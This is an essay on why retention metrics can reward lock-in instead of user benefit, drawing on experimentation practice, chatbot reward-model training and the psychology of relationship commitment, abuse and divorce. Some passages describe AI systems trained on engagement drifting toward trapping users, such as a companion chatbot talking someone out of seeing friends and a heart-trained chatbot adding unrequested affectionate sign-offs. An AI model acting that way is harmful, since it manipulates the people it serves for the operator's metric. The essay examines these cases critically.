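# Why retention metrics can reward lock-in instead of value

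## Retention metrics and the inference from staying to benefit

Retention is the share of users who are still using a product a stated time after they began, for example on day 30. Companies that run websites, apps and AI systems watch it closely, and they commonly read high retention as a sign that the product is good for its users. They are often right, but people also stay because the alternatives look poor or because leaving would be too difficult or expensive, and retention includes all of these users. The difference between users who stay because they benefit and users who stay for other reasons matters more once a company starts training its systems to raise retention.

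Suppose two people sign up for the same AI assistant on the same day. Ana uses it to draft letters and check contracts. It saves her time every day, and she could easily switch if a better rival came along. Ben moves a year of work notes into it in his first week, closes his old note-taking account, and then finds that the assistant can't export the notes. He later tries a rival and likes it better. Both open the app on day 30, and the company counts each of them as one returning user, regardless of why they came back.

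### What the metrics count

To work out retention, an analyst picks a cohort, usually everyone who started on the same day, and checks how many of them turn up later:

day-X retention = (cohort members active on day X) ÷ (all cohort members)

Google's *[GA4] Retention overview report*, a help page for its web analytics software, gives an example in which four people visit a site on October 1. Three return on October 2, two on October 8 and one on October 31, so day-1 retention is 75%, day-7 retention is 50% and day-30 retention is 25%. If Ana and Ben made up a whole cohort, its day-30 retention would be 100%.

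Companies measure retention differently. Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) counts a chatbot user as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after first using it.

Churn is the loss of existing users. In a subscription business, it is clear when customers leave because they have to cancel, and the churn rate is the share who cancel in a month. With a free app, someone who is absent on day 30 may return on day 31, so the company has to decide how long an absence counts as leaving.

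Session length, by contrast, is how long one sitting lasts, in minutes or messages. According to Google's *About Analytics sessions*, a session starts when a person opens the app or page and, by default, ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. If 100 sessions total 1,000 minutes, the average session length is 10 minutes.

For many tools, short sessions with high retention are the healthy pattern. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give the classic example from web search. When a search engine gets worse, people have to type more queries to find what they want, so the number of queries goes up for a while. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend counting repeat visits instead, because people who keep getting bad results eventually go elsewhere.

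Many dashboards also show what the industry calls stickiness, a ratio of active users, most often daily active users divided by monthly active users. If 1,000 people used an app in the past 30 days and 200 of them used it in the past day, the ratio is 20%. It is a cruder measure than retention because it ignores who the users are, so it could stay at 20% for a year while the whole user base turned over. Unity, which makes software for game developers, warns in its documentation that new players can hide the departure of old ones.

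### From staying to benefit

OpenAI made the usual inference from retention to benefit when it wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People who build such products are taught to think the same way. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments, gives active days per user as an example of a goal and calls more frequent visits "a great outcome".

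Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, the idea that what people choose shows what they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest formal version, in which X counts as at least as good as Y for a person who chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. On day 30 Ana could have used a rival assistant or none, but she used this one, so by that definition she ranks it at least as high as the alternatives.

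Inferring benefit from preference requires a further assumption. A company would like to know a product's value, meaning how much better off a person is with it than without it, by their own considered judgement or by outcomes they care about. But people can prefer what is bad for them, because they believe something false or are putting someone else first. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, accept this and still defend a limited form of the inference. They argue that preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for people when those people are pursuing their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

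In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) doubt that users are good judges at the moment of choosing. Their example is a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking one. If an item in the feed appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to stop. Longer sessions would mean happier users if the model had no impulsive self, but with one, people can spend a long time on a platform and get very little out of it, even if its operator wants them to be happy.

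That objection is serious for session length but weaker for retention, because in the same model the forward-looking self decides whether to open the platform by weighing what the whole visit is likely to be worth. Under this model, a person who comes back on day 30 has made a considered decision to return.

Ben's case is awkward because he meets Hausman and McPherson's conditions. He knows his own interests, has thought about the choice, and has correctly concluded that keeping his notes is worth putting up with a worse assistant. The problem is that he can only stay and keep the notes or leave and lose them. He cannot leave with the notes, so his choice does not show how he would rank that option. Better theories of choice do not solve this. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) proposes a stricter test for people who choose inconsistently, in which x beats y only if the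 person never chooses y when x is available. Even under this test, an observer learns nothing about a pair of options until somebody has had the chance to choose between them.

Ben is locked in, which means he stays but would leave if he could do so without losing or paying anything and if his alternatives had not been made worse. His notes are a switching cost, something a person loses or pays by leaving. People can also be locked in without an obvious switching cost if their alternatives have been made worse. For example, a companion chatbot might gradually talk someone out of seeing friends. Deleting the account would take seconds, but the person would have less of a social life to return to.

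Lock-in and value can coexist. Ben may well be better off with this assistant than with none, but he is still locked in, because he would switch to the rival if he could take his notes with him. A switching cost also doesn't always produce lock-in. If Ana had stored a year of notes in the assistant, leaving would be just as hard for her as for Ben, but she would stay even if she could take her notes with her.

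AI systems complicate this inference further because they can change what their users want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that when a system can alter people's preferences, or their sense of what is feasible, observed engagement alone is no longer enough to show that they are better off. The stronger the system's influence, the more independent evidence of well-being an evaluator needs.

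### Why companies rely on retention anyway

Retention is cheap to record because software logs visits automatically, with no need for surveys or paid raters. It also looks more objective than the alternatives. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a paper from the chatbot company Chai Research, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) rejected human ratings of conversations as subjective, expensive and hard to scale. They described retention as the overall metric that commercial firms often aim to optimise.

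Retention also matters financially because a customer who stays keeps paying or seeing advertisements. In *Retention Is All You Need*, Rodriguez and Immerman (2025), partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, call retention the most important input when projecting five-year returns on the cost of winning a customer. They compare extra spending on sales without retention to pouring water into a leaky bucket.

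Retention does reflect quality to some extent. Han and colleagues compared Meta AI users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still using it in the second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in a user's rate of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, and the same increase in thumbs-down reactions with 7% lower odds. These correlations are modest, and correlations with retention can be badly misleading. Kohavi and Longbotham report that Microsoft Office users who see more crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more crashes and are also less likely to cancel. Han and colleagues guarded against this problem by controlling for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, and their result is in the direction one would expect if people tend to leave products they dislike.

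Retention is stronger evidence of a product's value when customers can easily leave. Rodriguez and Immerman, two investors writing for founders, argue that customers on monthly plans can leave without trouble, so if they are still there after the third month, the product probably has staying power. They warn that high retention on annual contracts gives a "false sense of security" because those customers are locked in, and they advise founders to look at actual usage instead.

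### How a metric becomes a target

A company can misjudge its product if it treats retention as evidence that users benefit. If it also uses retention to select or train the product, it can change the product in ways that keep users without benefiting them. This happens in two main ways.

One is the A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on separate groups of users. Software assigns each user at random to version A or version B and keeps them there, and analysts compare the averages:

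effect of B = (average of the metric in group B) − (average in group A)

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets which version, so a difference too large to be noise must come from the change. In 2012 an employee at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, proposed a longer headline for advertisements, and the idea waited months to be tested. When a developer tried it, revenue rose 12%, then worth over $100 million a year in the United States, as *Introduction and Motivation* recounts. Bing runs more than 10,000 such experiments a year. When a company runs thousands of tests and keeps the winning changes, the metric it uses to pick winners shapes its product.

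Randomisation solves the Office problem but not Ben's. Suppose version B hides the export button, and more of its users are still there on day 30. The test correctly shows that hiding the button raised retention, but it doesn't measure whether those users stayed because they liked the product better.

The other way is training. Engineers train a reward model to score outputs, and can use its scores to train or select another model's behaviour. Han and colleagues built one from heart reactions, which users of Meta's chatbot leave on about one message in a thousand. They took a million replies, each with the conversation before it, labelled them 1 for a heart and 0 for none, and trained a language model to predict the chance that a new reply would get a heart.

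They then used that model in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's settings to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training pushed the chatbot towards replies like that one. On other prompts, they trained the same chatbot with reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its tone had turned noticeably bubbly and its helpfulness scores had dropped. Pushing too hard on hearts also led the chatbot to end messages with unrequested lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart to close a conversation warmly, so training reinforced these goodbyes.

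Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because, of the reactions they examined, hearts correlated best with retention, but they caution that retention itself is much harder to model. Part of the difficulty is that retention is slow to measure. As Irvine and colleagues point out, a company must keep the same users on the same chatbot for 30 days to measure day-30 retention. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, require a usable metric to be measurable within the short span of an experiment. So engineers tend to train on a quicker proxy for retention, which for some chatbots has been whether the user sends another message.

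The practice is current and extends well beyond chatbots. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest trains its recommendation systems on proxies for long-term engagement and retention, such as deeper sessions and interest in new kinds of content. A/B tests showed gains in retention-related metrics, and Pinterest has deployed the method in several parts of its service. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that engagement and user welfare frequently diverge in commercial AI assistants because the engagement metric is also the optimisation target.

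Some developers have recognized that retention metrics can reward lock-in and have designed their systems to avoid it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a dialogue system whose training signal combines signs of therapeutic progress with relational signs, so that retention is not rewarded on its own. A rise in distress or complaints would have stopped the experiment. The paper concedes that the same method would work just as well for optimizing engagement alone.

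A system rewarded for retention can produce lock-in even if nobody wants users trapped, because its score rises both when it helps Ana more and when Ben's notes become harder to move. Which of the two it drifts towards presumably depends on what each costs the company, how strongly each affects the count, and what else the company measures. Working out when rewarding retention produces lock-in requires separating the reasons people stay. Psychologists who study couples do this with the investment model, which treats satisfaction, the quality of alternatives and investment as separate causes of commitment.

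## How satisfaction, alternatives and investment keep people in relationships

*The Investment Model of Commitment Processes* (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga, 2011) uses an anecdote to show that psychologists in the mid-1970s could explain why people are drawn to each other but not why they stay. In the summer of 1976, Caryl Rusbult, then a psychology graduate student, was driving back from Los Angeles when her travelling companion asked why people stick with their partners. Rusbult described at length the research on physical appearance, shared attitudes and similar topics, and her companion then asked the same question again.

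Rusbult's answer was the investment model, which builds on an older theory she had studied in a seminar a few months before the trip.

### Satisfaction and dependence

Interdependence theory, which John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set out in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), defines a person's outcome from a relationship as the rewards, such as affection and good company, minus the costs, such as arguments and lost free time. People compare this outcome with two standards. The comparison level is what they expect from relationships in general, and they are satisfied if the outcome is above it. The comparison level for alternatives is the best outcome they think they could get elsewhere, whether from another partner, living alone or spending more time with friends. If the outcome is above this second standard, they depend on the relationship, meaning they would be worse off without it.

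Since the standards differ, people can be satisfied without being dependent, or dependent without being satisfied. Suppose four people each get an outcome of 6 out of 10 from their relationships:

| Person | Expects from relationships | Best alternative | Satisfied? | Dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | 4 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Carla | 8 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Joe | 8 | 8 | No | No |

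Priya doesn't ask for much from a partner, so she is happy with hers, and she would hate to live alone. Tom is just as happy with his girlfriend, but he has met someone he likes even more and will probably leave. Carla expected a lot more from marriage, but she has moved to a town where she knows nobody and thinks being single there would be worse, so she stays. Joe is as disappointed as Carla, but he has a busy life with his friends and would enjoy being single, so he leaves.

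Carla's position is an example of nonvoluntary dependence, in which a person relies on an unsatisfying relationship because the alternatives are poor or they have too much to lose.

A year later, Priya and Carla are still with their partners and Tom and Joe are not. Anyone who took staying as a sign of satisfaction would be wrong about Carla, who stayed though dissatisfied, and Tom, who left though satisfied. Staying is a poor guide in this example because all four relationships are equally good. In real life some relationships are much better than others, and a better relationship makes people both more satisfied and more dependent on it, so staying is some evidence of quality.

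### Adding investment

If these two standards were all that mattered, Tom would leave as soon as someone better came along. Rusbult and colleagues argue that few relationships would last on those terms, because affection comes and goes and many couples stay together despite tempting alternatives. Rusbult therefore added investment, meaning what a person has put into a relationship, or tied to it, that would be lost or worth less if it ended. Rusbult (1983), in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, wrote the model as two short equations:

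satisfaction = (rewards − costs) − comparison level

commitment = satisfaction − quality of alternatives + investment

Commitment here means the intention to stay and the feeling of attachment, whatever causes them. In the model, people stay or leave according to how committed they are.

Rusbult has people judge their alternatives in much the same way as they judge the relationship itself. If they hold both to the same expectations, the comparison level cancels out:

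commitment = (outcome − comparison level) − (alternative − comparison level) + investment = outcome − alternative + investment

With no investments, Priya and Carla both score 6 − 3 = 3, so they are equally committed, although Priya is happy and Carla isn't. Tom scores 6 − 8 = −2. But if he and his girlfriend share a flat and most of their friends, and he values these at 3, his score rises to 1 and he may well stay. Ben, who keeps using the worse assistant because it holds his notes, is in the same position. The numbers are only illustrative, since the model gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and sets no cut-off at which people leave.

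Rusbult distinguished two kinds of investment. Intrinsic investments, such as time, emotional effort and shared secrets, go directly into the relationship. Extrinsic investments, such as mutual friends or a shared home, start outside the relationship and become tied to it. Ben's notes are extrinsic because he had them before the assistant. Any hours he spent teaching the assistant how he likes his letters written are an intrinsic investment.

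Investments are tied more closely to one particular relationship than rewards are. A partner's sense of humour is a reward that someone might also find in their next partner, but the years they spent getting to know the first partner are an investment they can't transfer to a new relationship. Mutual friends can be both, since they are good company while a couple is together and some of them may be hard to keep after a break-up.

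People can also be invested in things that haven't happened yet. Rusbult and colleagues describe work by Goodfriend and Agnew, who found that a couple's plans for the future predicted commitment over and above what the partners had already put in. This would help explain why people who have just met can be very committed.

The model was developed when social scientists were fascinated by people who persist in losing ventures. One of their examples was the dollar auction, in which the highest bidder wins a dollar but the second-highest bidder must also pay, so both have a reason to keep bidding past a dollar. Investments can keep people in relationships in a similar way, but staying because of them isn't always irrational. Someone who would lose a home and half their friends by leaving has good reason to consider that loss.

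### The 1983 study

Rusbult tested the equations on 17 men and 17 women at Franklin and Marshall College, each from a different couple. They had been dating for about four weeks on average when the study began. Every 17 days for seven months, or until the relationship ended, they rated their rewards, costs, alternatives, investments, satisfaction and commitment, mostly on nine-point scales. One investment question was about how many people, objects and activities they would lose, or value less, if the relationship ended. Rusbult didn't measure the comparison level, because she thought people would find it very difficult to separate what they were getting from what they expected.

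Ten of the 34 relationships (29%) ended during the study. The figure was 31% among volunteers who did not take part, so filling in the questionnaires doesn't seem to have changed whether couples stayed together.

Rusbult's first analysis used the ratings from every questionnaire. Satisfaction predicted commitment with a regression weight of .845, alternatives with −.500 and investment with .840, all in the direction she expected. Together they accounted for 89% of the variance, but that figure overstates their contribution because the regression also included a term for each participant, which absorbs lasting differences between people. The equation for satisfaction did less well. Rewards had a weight of .890, but the weight for costs was only .045 and not statistically significant. Costs lowered satisfaction only in the later months, perhaps because new couples are on their best behaviour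 and forgive each other's faults.

For her second analysis, Rusbult worked out how fast each person's ratings rose or fell over the seven months and looked at which changes went together. Satisfaction had a weight of .244, alternatives −.459 and investment .397, and the three accounted for 78% of the variance in how commitment changed. Growth in the students' commitment was tied more strongly to worsening alternatives and rising investment than to rising satisfaction. That ranking is uncertain with so few people, but it is a reason not to assume that growing commitment mostly reflects growing satisfaction.

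She then compared 24 people who stayed in their relationships, four whose partners left them, whom she called abandoned, and five who left. These are the average trends, with a positive number for a rise:

| Rating | Stayers (24) | Abandoned (4) | Leavers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | .488 | .292 | .027 |
| Costs | .159 | .458 | .779 |
| Satisfaction | .423 | .353 | −.072 |
| Quality of alternatives | −.411 | −.154 | .463 |
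| Investment | .542 | .598 | −.200 |
| Commitment | .514 | .248 | −.339 |

People who ended their relationships fit the model well. Their costs rose, their alternatives improved, and they withdrew some of what they had invested. For people whose partners left them, costs rose almost three times as fast as for stayers, and satisfaction grew more slowly. Yet they kept investing at least as heavily as stayers did, their alternatives got worse, and they did not leave. Rusbult called this entrapment. A retention metric would have counted these people as retained until their partners left them.

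However, the abandoned group had only four people, and their satisfaction was still rising almost as fast as the stayers', so "entrapment" is a strong word for their situation. Rusbult and colleagues wrote in 2011 that satisfaction fell among both the leavers and the abandoned, but in the 1983 figures it fell only among the leavers.

The stayers' alternatives got worse too, and Rusbult offered two possible reasons. Other people may stop approaching someone who is in a relationship, which is a real loss of options, or the person may come to find other people less appealing. Either would lower the person's rating of their alternatives, so the rating alone doesn't show which happened.

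### Larger samples

Thirty-four students in new relationships are a small sample, but the main results have held up elsewhere. Rusbult, Johnson and Morrow (1986), in *Predicting Satisfaction and Commitment in Adult Romantic Involvements*, mailed questionnaires to people in the Lexington, Kentucky phone book and got usable answers from 130 who were in serious relationships, about three quarters of them married. Satisfaction, alternatives and investment again predicted commitment. Costs were again only weakly related to satisfaction across the whole sample, with a correlation of −.11, compared with .67 for rewards. Beals, Impett and Peplau (2002) found strong support for the model in survey data from 301 lesbian couples.

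*Commitment and its theorized determinants* (Le and Agnew, 2003) pooled 52 studies with 11,582 participants. The average correlation with commitment was .68 for satisfaction, −.48 for alternatives and .46 for investment, according to the summary by Rusbult and colleagues. Since the three are also correlated with each other, Le and Agnew estimated the weight of each with the other two held constant. Satisfaction's weight was .510, about twice the size of those for alternatives (−.217) and investment (.240). Together the three accounted for 61% of the variance in commitment.

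*Commitment in relationships*, an update by Tran, Judge and Kashima (2019), covered 202 samples and 50,427 participants. Satisfaction was again the strongest predictor, with a correlation of .65, followed by investment at .53 and alternatives at −.43. Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2021) report in *Antecedents of the Attitudes Toward Singlehood Among Young Adults* that the three predictors accounted for 54% of the variance in the update, somewhat less than before.

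Researchers have also used the model to study loyalty to brands, banks and employers. Le and Agnew found that it works for jobs and other commitments that aren't to a person, but significantly less well than it does for relationships. So the same three causes probably keep people using a product, but the figures for couples may not apply to apps.

Commitment is an intention to stay, while a retention metric measures whether people actually do. Le and Agnew found a correlation of .47 between commitment and later staying across 12 studies with 1,720 participants. That is strong for a single psychological measure, but it means commitment accounts for only about 22% of the variance in who stays.

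*Predicting nonmarital romantic relationship dissolution* (Le, Dove and colleagues, 2010) covers break-ups in a much larger body of research, with 137 studies and nearly 38,000 participants. On average, people whose relationships later ended had started out 0.83 standard deviations less committed than people whose relationships lasted. If commitment follows a bell curve in both groups, then about 72% of the time, a random person whose relationship lasted would have been more committed than a random person whose relationship ended.

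These figures probably understate how well commitment predicts a person's own decision to leave. Either partner can end a relationship, and VanderDrift, Agnew and Wilson (2009), in *Non-marital Romantic Relationship Commitment and Leave Behavior*, point out that people whose partners leave them start out about as committed as people whose relationships last. In a study that records only whether the couple is still together, these people count as failed predictions. This is less of a problem with apps, because the user is usually the one who leaves.

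### How far to trust the model

Most of this evidence is correlational, so poor alternatives and large investments may partly result from commitment. Rusbult and colleagues cite research showing that committed people disparage attractive alternatives. They also suggest that people who have made sacrifices for a partner come to see those sacrifices as investments.

A few experiments avoid this problem, though none studied real couples. In one of Rusbult's earliest studies, participants read about an imaginary couple whose costs, alternatives and investments differed between versions of the story. Agnew and colleagues later ran two experiments on Americans' support for the "war on terror" that varied all three of the model's causes at once. Support was strongest among participants who read that the war was achieving a lot, that the country had already lost many lives in it and that diplomacy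 was a poor alternative. It was weakest when all three were reversed. These results suggest that the three factors can cause commitment, but a person's opinion of a policy is easier to change than their attachment to a spouse.

Questionnaires may also fail to measure satisfaction and commitment separately. In *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 Americans in relationships 206 statements from 29 questionnaires meant to measure 27 different things. The answers fell into three groups: positive feelings, negative feelings and sex. "I am committed to maintaining my relationship with my partner" fell into the same group as statements about being happy with the relationship, and was just as typical of that group. A single general factor, roughly how good people feel about their relationship overall, explained 73% of the statements' shared variance.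 A second survey, with 1,439 people and a wider range of statements, had similar results.

Kim and colleagues think people may answer specific questions from a general feeling. Someone who can't remember how often their partner hugged them this week may reason that because they are happy, it must have been often. Statements about wanting the relationship to last shared something beyond the general factor, but it added very little.

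If questionnaires on satisfaction and commitment partly measure the same feeling, that overlap accounts for some of the .65 or .68 correlation between them, and satisfaction's lead over alternatives and investment as a predictor is probably exaggerated. This is less of a worry when researchers look at who leaves, because they are then predicting behavior rather than another questionnaire answer.

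The evidence is also mixed on whether satisfaction, alternatives and investment affect staying only through commitment, as the model predicts. Rusbult tested this in 1983 by predicting who would leave, first from those three factors and then with commitment added. Investment's weight fell from .288 to .061 (ignoring signs), as expected if investments keep people in relationships by making them feel committed. But the weight for alternatives was still .461, down from .638, and the weight for satisfaction barely changed, from .343 to .326. Rusbult called her conclusions tentative and acknowledged that the analyses violated some of regression's assumptions.

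VanderDrift and colleagues found that thinking about leaving is a step between low commitment and actually leaving. Their questionnaire included statements like "I have been thinking about ending our romantic relationship". In a study that followed people over time, these thoughts predicted leaving better than low commitment alone did, and people who had them left sooner.

### What staying reveals about satisfaction

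The pooled figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly satisfaction and staying are related. If satisfaction affects staying only through commitment, their correlation should be about .68 × .47 = .32, so satisfaction would account for around 10% of the variance in who stays. Any direct effect of satisfaction, like the one in the 1983 study, would raise the estimate, and the overlap between the questionnaires would lower it. On this estimate, people who stay are more satisfied on average than people who leave, but staying is only weak evidence that a particular person is satisfied.

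Satisfaction can also fall long before anyone leaves. Research in Germany's *Transition point in romantic relationships signals the beginning of their end* (2025) describes a study by Janina Bühler and Ulrich Orth that used national surveys from several countries. In relationships that ended, satisfaction declined gradually at first, then rapidly from one to two years before the break-up. So unhappy couples do tend to separate eventually, but a day-30 metric, or even a yearly one, would count many of them as retained while their relationships were getting worse.

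## Relationships that last without being good

Some unhappy couples stay together for decades, and some people go back to partners who hit them. But a barrier to leaving that traps one couple may help another get through a few bad years, so these cases don't prove that leaving should always be easy.

### Returning to an abusive partner

Rusbult and Martz (1995), in *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship*, used the investment model to study why some women leave a shelter and go straight back to the man they had fled. They compared the shelter's intake interviews with what the women did on leaving. Women who had poorer economic alternatives, had more invested in the relationship (for example, because they were married) or reported less severe abuse tended to be more committed to it. The more committed women were more likely to return immediately.

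A woman with no income of her own may have to choose between going back to her partner and not being able to pay rent.

Money and marriage are only part of the explanation. In *Using the Investment Model to Understand Battered Women's Commitment to Abusive Relationships*, Rhatigan and Axsom (2006) gave questionnaires to 51 women recruited through support organisations in North Carolina. Satisfaction predicted commitment more strongly than alternatives or investment did, although each of those also helped to predict it. A woman who has come to expect very little from men may be fairly satisfied with a partner who is dangerous to her, so asking people whether they are satisfied can also miss serious harm.

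Rhatigan and Axsom measured commitment but not whether the women left. *College Women's Stay/Leave Decisions in Abusive Dating Relationships* describes a study that followed 323 students over a ten-week term to see who left their partners. Its statistical model predicted which of the abused women would leave, but it combined the investment model's factors with childhood abuse, distress, self-esteem and a habit of avoiding problems, so its success is only partly evidence for the investment model.

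Commitment is an imperfect measure of being stuck in a relationship, because happy people score highly on it too. *Running on empty* (2017) therefore introduced a Nonvoluntary Dependence Scale, developed over three studies. Scores on the scale were related to commitment, investments and alternatives, but not to satisfaction. They also differed between people in aggressive and nonaggressive relationships, but the two groups' commitment levels did not.

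The lack of any link with satisfaction is a little surprising, since people who feel stuck ought to be less satisfied than average. Perhaps the scale mostly measures how hard people think it would be to leave, and some happy people would find it very hard. Either way, asking people about being stuck apparently gives researchers information that a satisfaction survey would not.

### How common unhappy marriages are

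Very few people tell an interviewer that their marriage is bad. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, 2% of men and 4% of women pick the lowest option, "not too happy". Researchers who study unhappy marriages therefore have to set the cutoff for "unhappy" above the lowest option, and their estimates depend on where they set it.

*Does Divorce Make People Happy?* (Waite, Browning and colleagues, 2002) used the National Survey of Families and Households, which asked Americans in the late 1980s to rate their marriages from one to seven. It counted anyone who answered four or lower as unhappy, which was 645 of 5,232 married adults, or 12%. *Unhappily Ever After* (Hawkins and Booth, 2005) looked for unhappiness that lasted, and found that just over 16% of people who stayed married for 12 years had scored below average on marital happiness at all four interviews.

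*Stable unhappy marriages* (Heaton and Albrecht, 1991) examines why such marriages last, using the same national survey that Waite and colleagues later analysed. Unhappy marriages were more stable among people who were older, had not been married before, had little social life, felt little control over their lives, or believed that divorce would make them less happy. Most of these factors fit the idea that people stay because their alternatives look poor. Commitment to marriage as an institution also predicted stability, but this doesn't fit the same explanation, because someone may think divorce is wrong even if they have a better alternative. Several other factors had little influence. Heaton and Albrecht concluded that considering costs, barriers and alternatives helps researchers choose what to measure, but doesn't help them predict which factors will matter most.

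### The case for staying

If unhappiness usually passes, a barrier to leaving may help people. Waite and colleagues found a good deal of evidence for this when they looked at the same 645 people five years later. Of those still with their spouses, 64% now rated their marriages as happy. The figure was 78% among those who had been very unhappy at the start, with a rating of one or two.

On average, people who had divorced or separated were no happier and had no higher self-esteem than people who had stayed. They also drank alcohol on more days each month (7.3 compared with 4.7), and only 19% of them were in a happy second marriage by then. Waite and colleagues also interviewed 55 people whose marriages had recovered from troubles such as alcoholism, affairs, illness and lost jobs. Many said they had outlasted their problems more than solved them.

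Waite and colleagues also argue that barriers to leaving help to make relationships good, as well as preserving good ones. One reason is that security allows people to invest. Suppose a wife could work for six years to put her husband through medical school. Both would be better off if they stayed together, because they would share a doctor's income. But she would pay now and benefit later, so if he could easily leave once he graduated, she might sensibly refuse. Waite and colleagues add that constantly asking whether a marriage is good enough to keep is exhausting, and that spouses who have ruled out leaving tend to judge each other's behaviour more kindly.

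That is a strong argument, but the 64% figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because people chose whether to stay. In a hypothetical group of 100 unhappy marriages, 50 would recover if the couple stayed together and 50 would not. If 22 of the second 50 end in divorce, 78 marriages remain, and 50 of those (64%) are happy five years later. But only 50% of the original marriages could have recovered, and none of the 22 that ended could have.

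The people who left were almost seven years younger on average than those who stayed, and more of them had reported that the husband was violent (21% compared with 9%). Waite and colleagues reply that if only the worst marriages had ended, divorce should have brought larger gains in well-being than it did. This is a fair point, although some of the divorces were recent, and just 32 people had remarried by the second interview. Waite and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the improvement is regression toward the mean. Someone who gives their marriage a one can't go any lower, and may have been having an unusually bad month. They doubt that this explains all of such a large change, but say they can't tell whether the people who divorced would have become happy by staying. They do think divorce helps when the marriage is violent.

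Hawkins and Booth came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They surveyed 2,033 married Americans by telephone in 1980 and followed up in 1983, 1988 and 1992. By the end, people in persistently unhappy marriages were less happy, less satisfied with life, less healthy and more distressed than others who had stayed married. They were no better off than divorced people on any of the five measures of well-being, and worse off on several. People who had divorced and remarried were happier than the unhappily married by over a third of a standard deviation. Those who had divorced and stayed single had better health, more satisfaction with life and higher self-esteem than the unhappily married.

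Selection affects this study too. Hawkins and Booth suggest that confident, healthy people may find it easier to leave, which would make divorced people look better off even if divorce hadn't helped them. They adjusted for how happy people were in 1980 but had no early measure of self-esteem. Their unhappy group was also unhappy only by comparison, since its members on average described each aspect of their marriages as "pretty happy".

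The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hawkins and Booth required people to score below average at all four interviews, which removes most of the marriages that recovered. Waite and colleagues included those marriages, and most of the unhappy spouses who stayed married recovered. So staying seems to turn out well for many unhappy people and badly for a sizeable minority. A barrier to leaving keeps both groups married, and someone having a bad year can't be sure which group they are in.

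### What happened when divorce became easier

It is hard to learn much more by comparing people who leave with people who stay, because they differ in many ways. A change in the law that makes leaving easier is more useful to study, because it applies to every couple in a state, whether their relationship is good or bad.

Before states began reforming their divorce laws, mostly around 1970, an American who wanted a divorce generally needed their spouse's consent or proof that the spouse had done something wrong, such as adultery. They could leave without a divorce, but they couldn't remarry or claim a share of the couple's assets. Many states then introduced unilateral divorce, which either spouse can get without the other's agreement. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2006) compared 36 states and Washington, DC, which made this change, with the other 14 states,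 which had made it earlier or not at all.

Stevenson and Wolfers drew on national surveys from 1976 and 1985 that asked couples how they settled conflicts. The share of couples in which the husband had been violent in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reform states and rose by 2.5 points in the others, which left it about a third lower in the reform states than it would otherwise have been. Women's suicide rates also fell, by 8% to 10% on average over the twenty years after reform, while men's showed no clear change. The number of women killed by their partners fell by about 10%, but Stevenson and Wolfers warn that the decline may have started before the laws changed.

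Some of the fall in violence presumably came from violent marriages ending. But Stevenson and Wolfers argue that divorce can't account for all of it, because more than one couple in ten reported some violence, and the reforms reduced the share of people who were married by only 1% to 2% over a decade. They attribute the rest to bargaining, since a husband has a reason to treat his wife better when she can leave without his permission, even if she never does. If they are right, easier exit helped many people who stayed, and a retention metric for marriages would have missed almost all of that benefit and shown only a slight drop.

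Their conclusion is less certain now than it was in 2006. Thirty-one states had changed their laws before the first violence survey, so the surveys missed the period when much of the effect should have appeared. The surveys also covered only couples who were living together, which makes it hard to tell whether marriages became less violent or violent marriages ended.

Assamidanov, Khalid and Stockham (2022), in *Revisiting Unilateral Divorce, Health, and Crime*, point out that the statistical method compares states that change their laws partly with states that have already changed theirs, which distorts the result if the effect of a reform grows over time. With newer methods, they found no significant effect on killings by partners, and none on women's suicide once they controlled for other differences between states. However, with those controls they still estimated a 7% fall in women's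 suicide, close to the original 8%. Their analysis mostly shows that the data are too noisy to be confident, and they did not apply the newer methods to domestic violence.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Calabresi (2024), in *Don't Leave Me Alone*, cites studies that found less violence after divorce became easier in Spain and Egypt, but she found more in Mexico. Mexican states began to allow unilateral divorce in 2008, and between five and nine years after a state did so, physical violence against women by their partners was 7.2% higher than it would otherwise have been. The increase was mainly among women who stayed married, and only among those who probably had better options outside the marriage, such as women in cities. Calabresi suggests that some men used violence to stop their wives from leaving, and others because they resented their wives' new independence.

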